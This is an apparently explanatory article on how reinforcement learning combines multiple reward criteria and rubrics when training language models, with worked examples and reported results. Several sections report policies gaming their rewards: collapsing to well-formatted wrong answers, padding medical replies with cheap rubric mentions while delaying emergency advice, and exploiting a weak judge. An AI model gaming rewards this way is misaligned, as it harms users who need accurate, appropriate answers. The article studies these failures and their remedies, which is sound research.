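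No later study seems to have tested this formula directly, and its assumption of independence is doubtful if judges show a halo effect. *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also aims to limit compensation, but with a different formula. It scores each step of a model's reasoning about images mainly by the criterion that falls furthest short of an ideal value. It also adds a small multiple of the total shortfall, partly because a judge's error on one criterion would otherwise determine the whole score.

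### How group-relative training works

Whatever the rule, a training algorithm has to turn an answer's reward into a change in the policy. It does this with the *advantage*, which measures how much better an answer did than the policy's average for the same prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in all three of the earlier methods, trains a second network called a critic to estimate that average. According to Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaced the critic with a comparison between answers, which saves memory and works well for mathematics and other reasoning tasks:

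1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. Each answer gets a reward r.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage from the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation)

4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and limits how far one update can change the policy.

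If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The first answer has an advantage of 1.5, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.5. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### GDPO: normalising each reward first

The simplest way to use GRPO with several criteria is to add up the rewards and calculate the advantage from the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this discards information. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail criteria and each group has two answers. The better answer passes one criterion in a group with totals of 0 and 1, and both criteria in a group with totals of 0 and 2.

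| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Under GRPO, the two groups produce the same signal, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger difference in the second group. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) instead calculates an advantage for each criterion and then adds these up:

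A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

In the first group, the answers differ on only one criterion, which contributes ±0.71. In the second, both criteria contribute ±0.71, so the signal is twice as strong. A final step normalises the sums across all prompts in the batch, so the updates stay a similar size however many criteria there are.

GDPO doesn't distinguish all combinations of scores. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first two pass only criterion 1 and the third passes only criterion 2. All three totals are 1, so GRPO provides no training signal. With equal weights, GDPO provides none either, because each answer's two advantages cancel exactly, although the paper presents this as a case where GDPO does better.

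One might also try to fix the problem by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tested this on a task in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learns to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
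| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | **32.8%** | **80.7%** |

The version without the division never learned the format. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both criteria. It also scored higher with a model twice the size, but by smaller margins.

In the mathematics experiments, models were rewarded for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Across three models and five sets of problems, models trained with GDPO were more accurate than those trained with GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in 4 and equally accurate in 1. They exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. But on AIME, the hardest set, both methods left all three models less accurate than before training.

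### How spread and overlap change the weights

Normalising each reward separately also changes how much the criteria count. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO in effect divides each weight by the standard deviation of that criterion's scores within the group:

effective weight = wₖ/(standard deviation of rₖ)

Suppose one of eight answers is correct and four have the right format. The standard deviations are 0.35 for correctness and 0.53 for format. With nominal weights of 1, the effective weights are 2.8 and 1.9, so correctness counts about one and a half times as much as format. This can help distinguish answers whose scores have the same sum. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, shows that GRPO uses only the weighted sum of an answer's scores, so with equal weights it treats a correct answer in the wrong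 format like a wrong answer in the right format. In this group, GDPO gives them advantages of about 1.5 and 0.6 before the final step. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a criterion more weight when failures are rare, because the standard deviation would be the same if seven of the eight answers were correct.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation can be harmful when scores are continuous. If a judge gives two answers 0.90 and 0.92 for style, and only one answer is correct, the division makes the difference in style as large as the difference in correctness. Style then has 50 times the effective weight of correctness, though the 0.02 gap may be just noise in the judge's scores.

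Adding the rewards before normalising them lets the criterion whose scores vary most dominate the total. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared this with normalising each of two rewards before adding them, using mathematics problems and keeping everything else fixed. Accuracy stayed at its peak throughout training when the rewards were normalised first, but peaked early and then declined when they were added first. Neither order preserves the nominal weights, so an evaluator who wants a criterion to count for 30% has to check how much its scores vary.

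Correlation between the rewards changes their influence too. If two normalised rewards have weights w₁ and w₂ and a correlation of ρ, the covariance of their weighted sum with the second reward is

w₂ + ρw₁

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, length has a weight of 0.3, and the two scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The covariance with the combined reward is then 1.1 for length and 1.24 for accuracy, so training is likely to raise length scores along with accuracy scores, despite the small weight on length. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that whether this needs correcting depends on what the weight was supposed to mean.

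The paper's own correction transforms the rewards into uncorrelated quantities before adding them. On tool calling with three or four rewards, it achieved a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten pairs of runs, by nearly 4%. Accuracy on new questions did not improve, and with four rewards it was 3 percentage points lower, though only two runs tested this. The correction can also penalize a criterion it should reward. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the second reward's effective weight becomes negative once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment where the two rewards were almost identical, the policy learned to avoid the right format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

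Other changes to GDPO have had limited success. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the final normalisation for correlations, but when combined with GDPO this only multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, so the balance between criteria doesn't change. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO is still a form of weighting, in which conflicting criteria can pull the policy in opposite directions.

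### Easy rewards win despite small weights

In the mathematics experiments by Liu and colleagues, the policy learned to keep its answers short within about 100 training steps, whichever algorithm they used, and accuracy fell during that period. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with lower weights on length, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made almost no difference, changing the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The policy clearly started to write longer answers only at a weight of 0.25.

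A small weight on length is a weak safeguard because it reduces the reward for short answers, but they remain just as easy to write. On hard problems, all the answers in a group are often wrong. Only their length scores then differ, and normalisation scales that difference back up to full size.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a gate that gave credit for length only if the answer was correct. The AIME results for the same model were:

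| | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always counts | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always counts | 53.1% | **0.2%** |
| GRPO with the gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with the gate | **57.7%** | 12.3% |

After training with both GDPO and the gate, the model was more accurate and far fewer of its answers were too long. The gate led to more long answers than the plain sum did, which is reasonable if hard problems need more working. On the other four sets of problems, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 percentage points, so it helped mainly on the hardest problems.

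With the gate in place, the weights also became more useful, and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers. Because the gate puts correctness first, the weight can adjust how strongly the policy prefers a shorter correct answer to a longer one. Correctness is easy to check in mathematics, but most other text would need a judge, whose errors would carry over to the gate.

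### AMRP: weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' policy drifted towards short, correctly formatted wrong answers, a failure they call *reward-profile collapse*. Accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090 while the combined reward for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. No single reward was faulty, since a correct format and a suitable length are both desirable.

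Recovering from this state is difficult because GRPO can learn about accuracy only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. The researchers used groups of eight. If every answer had the same independent chance of being correct, about 9% of groups would contain no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and about 47% at 0.090. Real problems differ in difficulty, which changes these figures, but fewer correct answers generally mean fewer groups that GRPO can learn from.

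Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each criterion i, it keeps running estimates of the average score μᵢ, the standard deviation σᵢ and the recent change Δᵢ. It then calculates three factors, using the function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is near 0 for very negative x and close to x for large x:

- Shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5 × (average of all μ − μᵢ)), which is high if the criterion lags behind the others.
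- Volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ, which is high if its scores vary a lot relative to their average.
- Progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5 × Δᵢ), which is high if its scores are falling and low if they are rising.

The weight is proportional to the product of the three factors, and the K weights always add up to K:

wᵢ = K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ/(sum of SVP over all criteria)

Suppose accuracy has an average score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, format and length each have an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and none of the averages is changing. The weights are then about 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 each for format and length. A correct answer that fails on format and length gets a total reward of 2.73, while a wrong answer that passes on both gets 0.27. With equal weights, the correct answer would get 1 and the wrong answer 2.

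Yuan and colleagues tested AMRP with three training algorithms on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the model averaged 55.9%.

| Algorithm | Equal fixed weights | AMRP |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | **60.7%** |
| GDPO | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| PPO | 54.3% | 57.8% |

AMRP helped with all three algorithms, and only the policies trained with it were more accurate than the original model. But the same fixed weights did much less damage with GDPO and PPO than with GRPO, so the collapse depended on the algorithm as well as on the weighted sum. Combining the two remedies, AMRP and GDPO, gave lower accuracy than using AMRP with GRPO.

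Fixing the weight on accuracy at twice each of the other weights raised GRPO's accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9%, still well below the model's starting accuracy. When the researchers used the same weights only as a starting point and let AMRP adjust them, accuracy reached 57.4%. Removing any one of the three factors lowered AMRP's accuracy to between 56% and 57%, so no single factor accounts for the whole improvement.

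The gains varied between tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to answer questions with citations, replacing fixed weights with AMRP raised the correctness score from 37.4 to 65.7 and the citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. For Qwen3-4B, the correctness score rose only from 38.4 to 43.7. A third task used ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence as rewards, and AMRP improved the average by only about half a point out of 100. These three scores are highly correlated, which leaves little imbalance to correct. ArmoRM also scored the final answers, so the test could not detect whether the model had learned to exploit ArmoRM's errors.

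AMRP gives more weight to criteria that are lagging, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. If a judge is too strict on one criterion, or the criterion is impossible to satisfy on many prompts, that criterion's score stays low and its weight stays high. Yuan and colleagues let developers build in a preference for some criteria, and they caution that adaptive weights don't correct errors in the rewards.

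### Ranking the trained models by an average

The problem of combining criteria returns when researchers compare the trained models. Yuan and colleagues report the plain average of accuracy, format and length for each version of Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO. Their comparison includes DRBO, an earlier method with adaptive weights, in a version that favours criteria whose scores have recently improved:

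| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.35 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | **95.6** | **95.5** | **80.7** |
| AMRP | **60.7** | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.75 |

The model trained with fixed weights has a much higher average score than the one trained with AMRP, 75.35 to 66.75, although its accuracy is 23 points lower. Its average is also much higher than that of the untrained model, which was far more accurate. Using the same equal weights for training and evaluation makes the model look successful despite its loss of accuracy.

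If accuracy gets more than 51% of the total weight and format and length split the rest equally, AMRP scores higher than the fixed weights. It scores higher than DRBO only if accuracy gets more than 73%. Someone who reads the answers to mathematics problems would probably accept such weights. A developer whose software can't process an answer in the wrong format might not, because about 30% of AMRP's answers fail on format. Some of those failures happen on hard problems, where long working can reach the limit of 3,000 tokens before the model has closed the required tags, so the answer loses credit for both format and length.

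## Training experiments with long checklists of criteria

With a general criterion such as completeness, the judge has to work out what a complete answer to a particular question would contain. Many researchers now train policies with a *rubric* written for each question instead. If a parent writes that a baby has a fever, the rubric might include one criterion for asking the baby's age and another for naming the signs that need urgent care, each with its own weight. The judge then only checks whether the answer meets each criterion. Rubrics make it possible to use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers no program can check. But a rubric may have 30 or more criteria, which gives a policy many more ways to raise its reward than three or four general scores would.

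### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions, and researchers now use it as a benchmark and as a template for rubrics used in training. It has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI generated some of the conversations automatically and got others from people who were trying to make models fail. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and their rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. These cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, asking for missing context and global health, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*.

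A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or a penalty if it describes something an answer should not do, and GPT-4.1 acts as the judge, as TechRound reports. The score for one answer is

score = (points for all criteria that apply to the answer, including penalties)/(sum of all positive points)

Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points and a penalty of 8 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but recommends the drug scores (10 + 4 − 8)/20 = 0.3. Because the score is a weighted sum, also meeting the second criterion would offset 6 of the 8 penalty points, even though the drug would be just as dangerous.

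HealthBench also has 34 *consensus criteria*, which physicians wrote for use across many conversations. One example is whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear.

A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, and few rubrics penalize padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that HealthBench evaluations of leading models now penalize longer answers.

### Adding up verdicts or asking for one score

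*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria, which makes rewards comparable between questions with rubrics of different lengths.

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric, including a label for the importance of each criterion, and returns one overall score. This lets the judge treat a missed emergency as decisive even if the answer meets every other criterion. But as with any overall rating, the weights are hidden and a halo effect can influence the entire score. Most published work uses the explicit sum.

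### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the explicit sum on medical questions. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub, a dataset whose medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each, and then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses the same kind of criteria as the training. *Appropriateness* is the score on the consensus criteria, which were not used in training.

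Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall happened early in training. When the team repeated the training and checked the policy every 50 steps, appropriateness on a smaller set of questions dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. Appropriateness for the larger Qwen3-8B fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

After training, the answers were about four times as long as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two consensus criteria for that case. In another answer, the advice to call 911 came after 2,165 characters.

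All these scores come from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On verdicts that physicians had also given, its agreement with them was 0.62 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex responses it did clearly worse than the physicians (0.45 compared with 0.57). Scores from other judges changed in the same direction, but the size of the change varied. GPT-5.6 Luna's appropriateness scores fell from 33.7 to 14.4, while those of a judge from the same family as the training judge fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna compared pairs of answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94%, respectively, of the pairs with a clear verdict.

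### Testing other explanations

The team changed one thing at a time to find out whether the sum was the cause. The last row of the table shows the team's own method, ProRubric, which rewrites the criteria as a few groups.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
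| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a mild penalty for leaving the starting policy | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, with a penalty four times as strong | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
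| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Making answers 42% shorter hardly helped. The policy trained on one overall score wrote nearly as much as the one trained on the sum, yet its appropriateness was 10.7 points higher. Length alone therefore can't explain the fall, but it probably contributes, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

The strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy from learning. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help, even though this version also gave no credit for formatting and duplicate criteria.

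The training data were not the cause either. The team trained a copy of the model to imitate sample answers from RubricHub, without reinforcement learning, and its appropriateness rose to 66.3. Each sample was the best of six by rubric score, so this mild selection by score did no visible harm. The copy matched ProRubric on HealthBench coverage but did worse elsewhere, and the 8B version lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test.

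Only changes to how the criteria were combined raised appropriateness while the policy kept learning from the same criteria. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and asking for one overall score recovered nearly 40%.

An earlier study by Mahmoud and colleagues observed a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that leave out important failures. A further test gives this explanation some support. It added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. When the criterion scores were summed, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping, and coverage did not fall. With one overall score, appropriateness rose to 44.1. The new criterion closely resembles what the consensus criteria measure, which makes the test favourable to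 the explanation, but the results suggest that both the missing criterion and the summing lowered appropriateness.

### Why a sum favours cheap criteria

Under a sum, each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet. Suppose a user reports chest pain that needs emergency care, and the rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
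| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 10 | Yes | No |
| Names the signs that make it urgent | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists possible causes | 5 | No | Yes |
| Describes the usual tests | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a healthy diet | 4 | No | Yes |
| Reward under the sum | | 0.53 | **0.67** |
| Reward if the first two and the last three form groups | | **0.53** | 0.47 |

B gets the higher sum although it omits the advice that matters most. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, its expected reward is

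(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Raising the probability of the ambulance advice from 30% to 40% adds 0.033 to the expected reward, but requires the policy to get better at recognising emergencies. Raising the probability of the diet advice from 30% to 100% adds 0.093 and only requires adding a sentence to every answer. The reward therefore favours adding the diet advice, but this doesn't prove that training will find that strategy.

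The team checked the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows how much each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
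| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the reward was a sum over the criteria, an answer that lost its most important advice but gained one medical term could score about 6 points higher. Deleting the advice changed the reward no more than paraphrasing did. Even under ProRubric, the deletion lowered the reward only slightly, perhaps because many of the untrained model's answers were already failing the relevant group of criteria.

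### ProRubric: groups that must hold together

ProRubric makes credit for one criterion depend on others, which a sum can't do. This suits cases where preferential independence fails, as when a list of urgent signs is of little use without the advice to get help. It changes the rubric before training and leaves the training algorithm alone:

1. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as recognising an emergency or planning tests.
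2. It rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*. This names a fault that makes the answer fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.
3. Each group gets the total weight of its criteria, with penalties counted as positive weight. Anything the rubric penalized becomes something the answer must avoid.
4. The judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that pass:

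R = (W₁g₁ + … + W_K g_K)/(W₁ + … + W_K)

Here g is 1 if the group passes and 0 if it fails, and W is the group's weight. In the chest pain example, suppose the policy gives the ambulance advice in 30% of its answers, independently of whether it names the urgent signs. Making it 10 percentage points more likely to name the signs adds 0.016 to the expected reward, compared with 0.020 under the sum. If the policy gives the ambulance advice in 90% of its answers, the same improvement adds 0.048, so the reward for improving on the easy criterion, naming the signs, grows as the policy gets better at the hard one.

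The groups don't remove compensation, because the reward still adds them up. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. The group of criteria about possible causes counts twice as much as the group about the emergency, because its original criteria had twice the total weight.

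Compared with the sum, ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 on the smaller model and from 29.5 to 45.8 on the larger one. On the smaller model, coverage also rose, from 32.1 to 35.0, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. It is unclear whether the trained or untrained model is better overall, since the untrained model omits much of what the physicians asked for. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers in most pairs with a clear verdict, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose the untrained model's in 80% of them. With a mild penalty for moving away from the starting policy, ProRubric's results were more balanced, at 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

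The strict all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. A version with partial credit for each group did about equally well, and so did implicit aggregation, which needs no grouping. On the larger model, implicit aggregation scored 47.6 for appropriateness, slightly higher than ProRubric's 45.8. In all these versions, no criterion earns a fixed reward of its own.

### Results outside medicine

The team also trained policies for science questions, everyday dialogue and writing. For this comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored appropriateness on four general criteria, including whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. The table shows the change from the untrained model:

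| | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | **+16.0** | **+24.3** |

The difference between medicine and science is consistent with the incentive argument. An answer can meet many medical criteria by mentioning a condition or a test, whereas a science criterion may require a derivation. When the team inserted bare mentions into science answers, the reward stayed the same in 195 of 300 cases. However, correct but unrequested material raised the reward in all four subjects, and the team could not explain why appropriateness still rose for writing. The science rubrics also had 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

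In science, the judges disagreed about whether training on the sum had made the answers worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's more complete answers in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 151 pairs and the trained policy in 15. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, the sum scored 62.9, slightly better than ProRubric's 61.1. For a reader who wants an exhaustive list of methods, an extra item may make up for a missing one.

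Both models in these experiments are small, and each answer was a reply to a single prompt. Doctors often ask questions before giving advice, which single-prompt tests hardly capture.

### Equal weights without equal influence

The judges in these experiments gave yes-or-no verdicts, so criteria with the same weight counted equally. Many reward systems use finer scores based on how confident the judge is. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* examines scores of the form

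D = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

where the probabilities are the judge's own. A score above 0 means that the judge considers the criterion met. Judges are more confident about some criteria than about others. If a is the average score of answers that don't meet a criterion, and the average is Δ higher for answers that do, every score can be written as

D = a + ΔY + e

where Y is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and e is the remaining error. In an equal-weight average of K criteria, meeting a criterion therefore adds Δ/K to the reward on average, not 1/K. With Mistral-7B as the judge, Δ averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal weights could differ greatly in influence.

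Suppose answer A is engaging and well paced but has no title, while answer B has only a title. The judge is much more confident about titles:

| Criterion | A | B | A, clipped | B, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a title | −9 | 9 | −2 | 2 |
| Engaging tone | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Good pacing | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | −5 | **5** | **2** | −2 |

A meets two criteria and B meets only the one for the title. B still has the higher total because it scores 18 points more than A on the title and only 4 points less on each of the two criteria A meets.

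When the researchers equalised the gaps by replacing D with (D − a)/Δ, the share of answer groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. This happened even though they used labels showing which criteria each answer really met.

One reason is that dividing by a small gap magnifies errors. Suppose two answers both lack an engaging tone, but the judge gives them −1 and −3. Dividing this meaningless difference by 4 turns it into 0.5, half the reward for meeting a criterion. For the title, which has a larger gap, the same difference would shrink to 0.11. Equalising also removes the imbalance where it helped. Mistral-7B ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer, compared with 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

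The researchers' alternative is to limit how much any one score can contribute:

1. Collect all the scores that a group of answers to one question received, across all criteria.
2. Split them into a low and a high cluster, so that the total distance of scores from the median of their cluster is as small as possible.
3. Use the two medians as limits and move every score outside them to the nearer limit.
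4. Average the scores for each answer.

In the example, the medians are −2 and 2. Clipping reduces the title's influence to that of the other criteria, and A comes out ahead. Unlike division, clipping never enlarges an error. The table shows the share of groups that each method ranked entirely correctly, with two judges and two datasets:

| | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
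|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 75.30% | 84.89% | 14.87% | 36.99% |
| Equal gaps | 70.26% | 79.14% | 12.39% | 21.95% |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 31.41% | 62.83% | 2.30% | 17.17% |
| Clipped scores | **77.22%** | **85.37%** | **16.11%** | **42.12%** |

Yes-or-no verdicts did badly largely because they produce many ties, which count as errors here. Clipping improved the ranking in all four cases, though usually by less than using a better judge did. The benefit of clipping was clearer when the researchers used the scores to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks. The model's result on WritingBench, a writing test scored from 10 to 100, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the original scores and to 52.2 with clipped ones.

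The correct ranking in these tests is, by definition, the one that puts the answer meeting more criteria first. Answer B in the chest pain example would therefore count as better than answer A, since it meets four criteria and A meets only two. Clipping makes a sum more accurately reflect the number of criteria met, but easy criteria can still outweigh an essential one.

### Gates on essential criteria

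Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address that problem directly with a gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, where they train a model to answer questions about images. They label each criterion as essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. The gate gives an answer no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more of them. Otherwise, the answer gets the weighted sum of its scores. Answers that are repetitive or mix languages also get no reward.

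The researchers trained a model with 30 billion parameters on three datasets and compared this reward with one that depends only on the final answer. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks:

| Training data | Reward for the final answer | Rubric with gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | **77.7** |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | **78.1** |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | **78.2** |

Most of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the gains don't just reflect a lenient judge. But the gains can't be credited to the gate, because the comparison doesn't include the same rubric without one. The method also checks many criteria with a program and hides the image from the judge, so that the judge can't fill in an answer the policy never gave.

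Yu and colleagues also rescale scores within each group of answers before applying the gate, so the gate can penalize answers that are nearly as good as the best in their group. If all answers do well on a criterion but not equally well, the best one gets 1 and the others get between 0.5 and 1. An answer slightly behind the best on two essential criteria then gets no reward, even if its original scores were 0.98. This is probably rare, because the rubrics had only about three criteria per question.

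Strict rules can also leave the policy with little to learn from, because GRPO gets no signal from a question if every answer in the group fails the gate. A version of ProRubric that put all the rubric's criteria into one group had a similar problem because about two thirds of its groups of answers received identical rewards.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder rule to train agents that operate software tools. An agent that violates a strict criterion gets a penalty score for that aspect of its behaviour, such as safe tool use. The total is still a weighted sum of the scores for four aspects, so good scores on the other three can partly offset the penalty. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simple rule-based reward. Tool-calling accuracy also fell, from 83.7% to 79.5%.

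### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the weighted sum but omit a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step, leaving at least three. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria. Otherwise, a policy can learn one trick that raises its score at every step. For example, opening every answer with a neat bulleted list may satisfy "well-organized" regardless of what the answer says.

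The researchers used GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive judge, score the policy on questions from other benchmarks. Without omission, the stronger judge's score for medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the policy met about 98% of its training criteria according to the training judge, so there were few unmet criteria for others to make up for. The main failure here was that the training judge accepted answers that a stronger judge would reject.

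The table shows the stronger judge's average scores over the last third of training, for three sizes of Qwen3:

| | Medicine, no omission | 30% omitted | 50% omitted | Science, no omission | 30% omitted | 50% omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | **30.1** | 50.4 | 56.8 | **57.4** |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | **26.2** | 41.6 | **47.0** | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | **18.0** | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | **37.8** |

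The gains in science are fairly convincing, but those in medicine may be mostly due to chance. The 4B medical run with half the criteria omitted scored 26.2 at first but only 23.1 when the researchers repeated it, about the same as the run with no criteria omitted.

Omission also slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The best 8B score during training was about the same with and without omission in medicine, and only about 2 points higher with it in science. In science, the policy without omission peaked at 67.5, 10 points above the best average late in training. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a stronger judge could therefore gain more from stopping near the peak than from omission.

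Random omission doesn't change the balance between criteria on average. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, the expected difference between two answers' weighted totals is (1 − f) times the full difference, and GRPO's normalisation removes that factor. But omission adds noise, and it adds more when a lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Suppose one answer leads on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. With f = 0.5, both leads average 2, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that exploit a single criterion, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

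Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random omission. If three criteria have the same content and each is independently omitted 50% of the time, all three are omitted together only 12.5% of the time. Omitting similar criteria as a block raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons of model size and subject, but most of these comparisons used one run per method.

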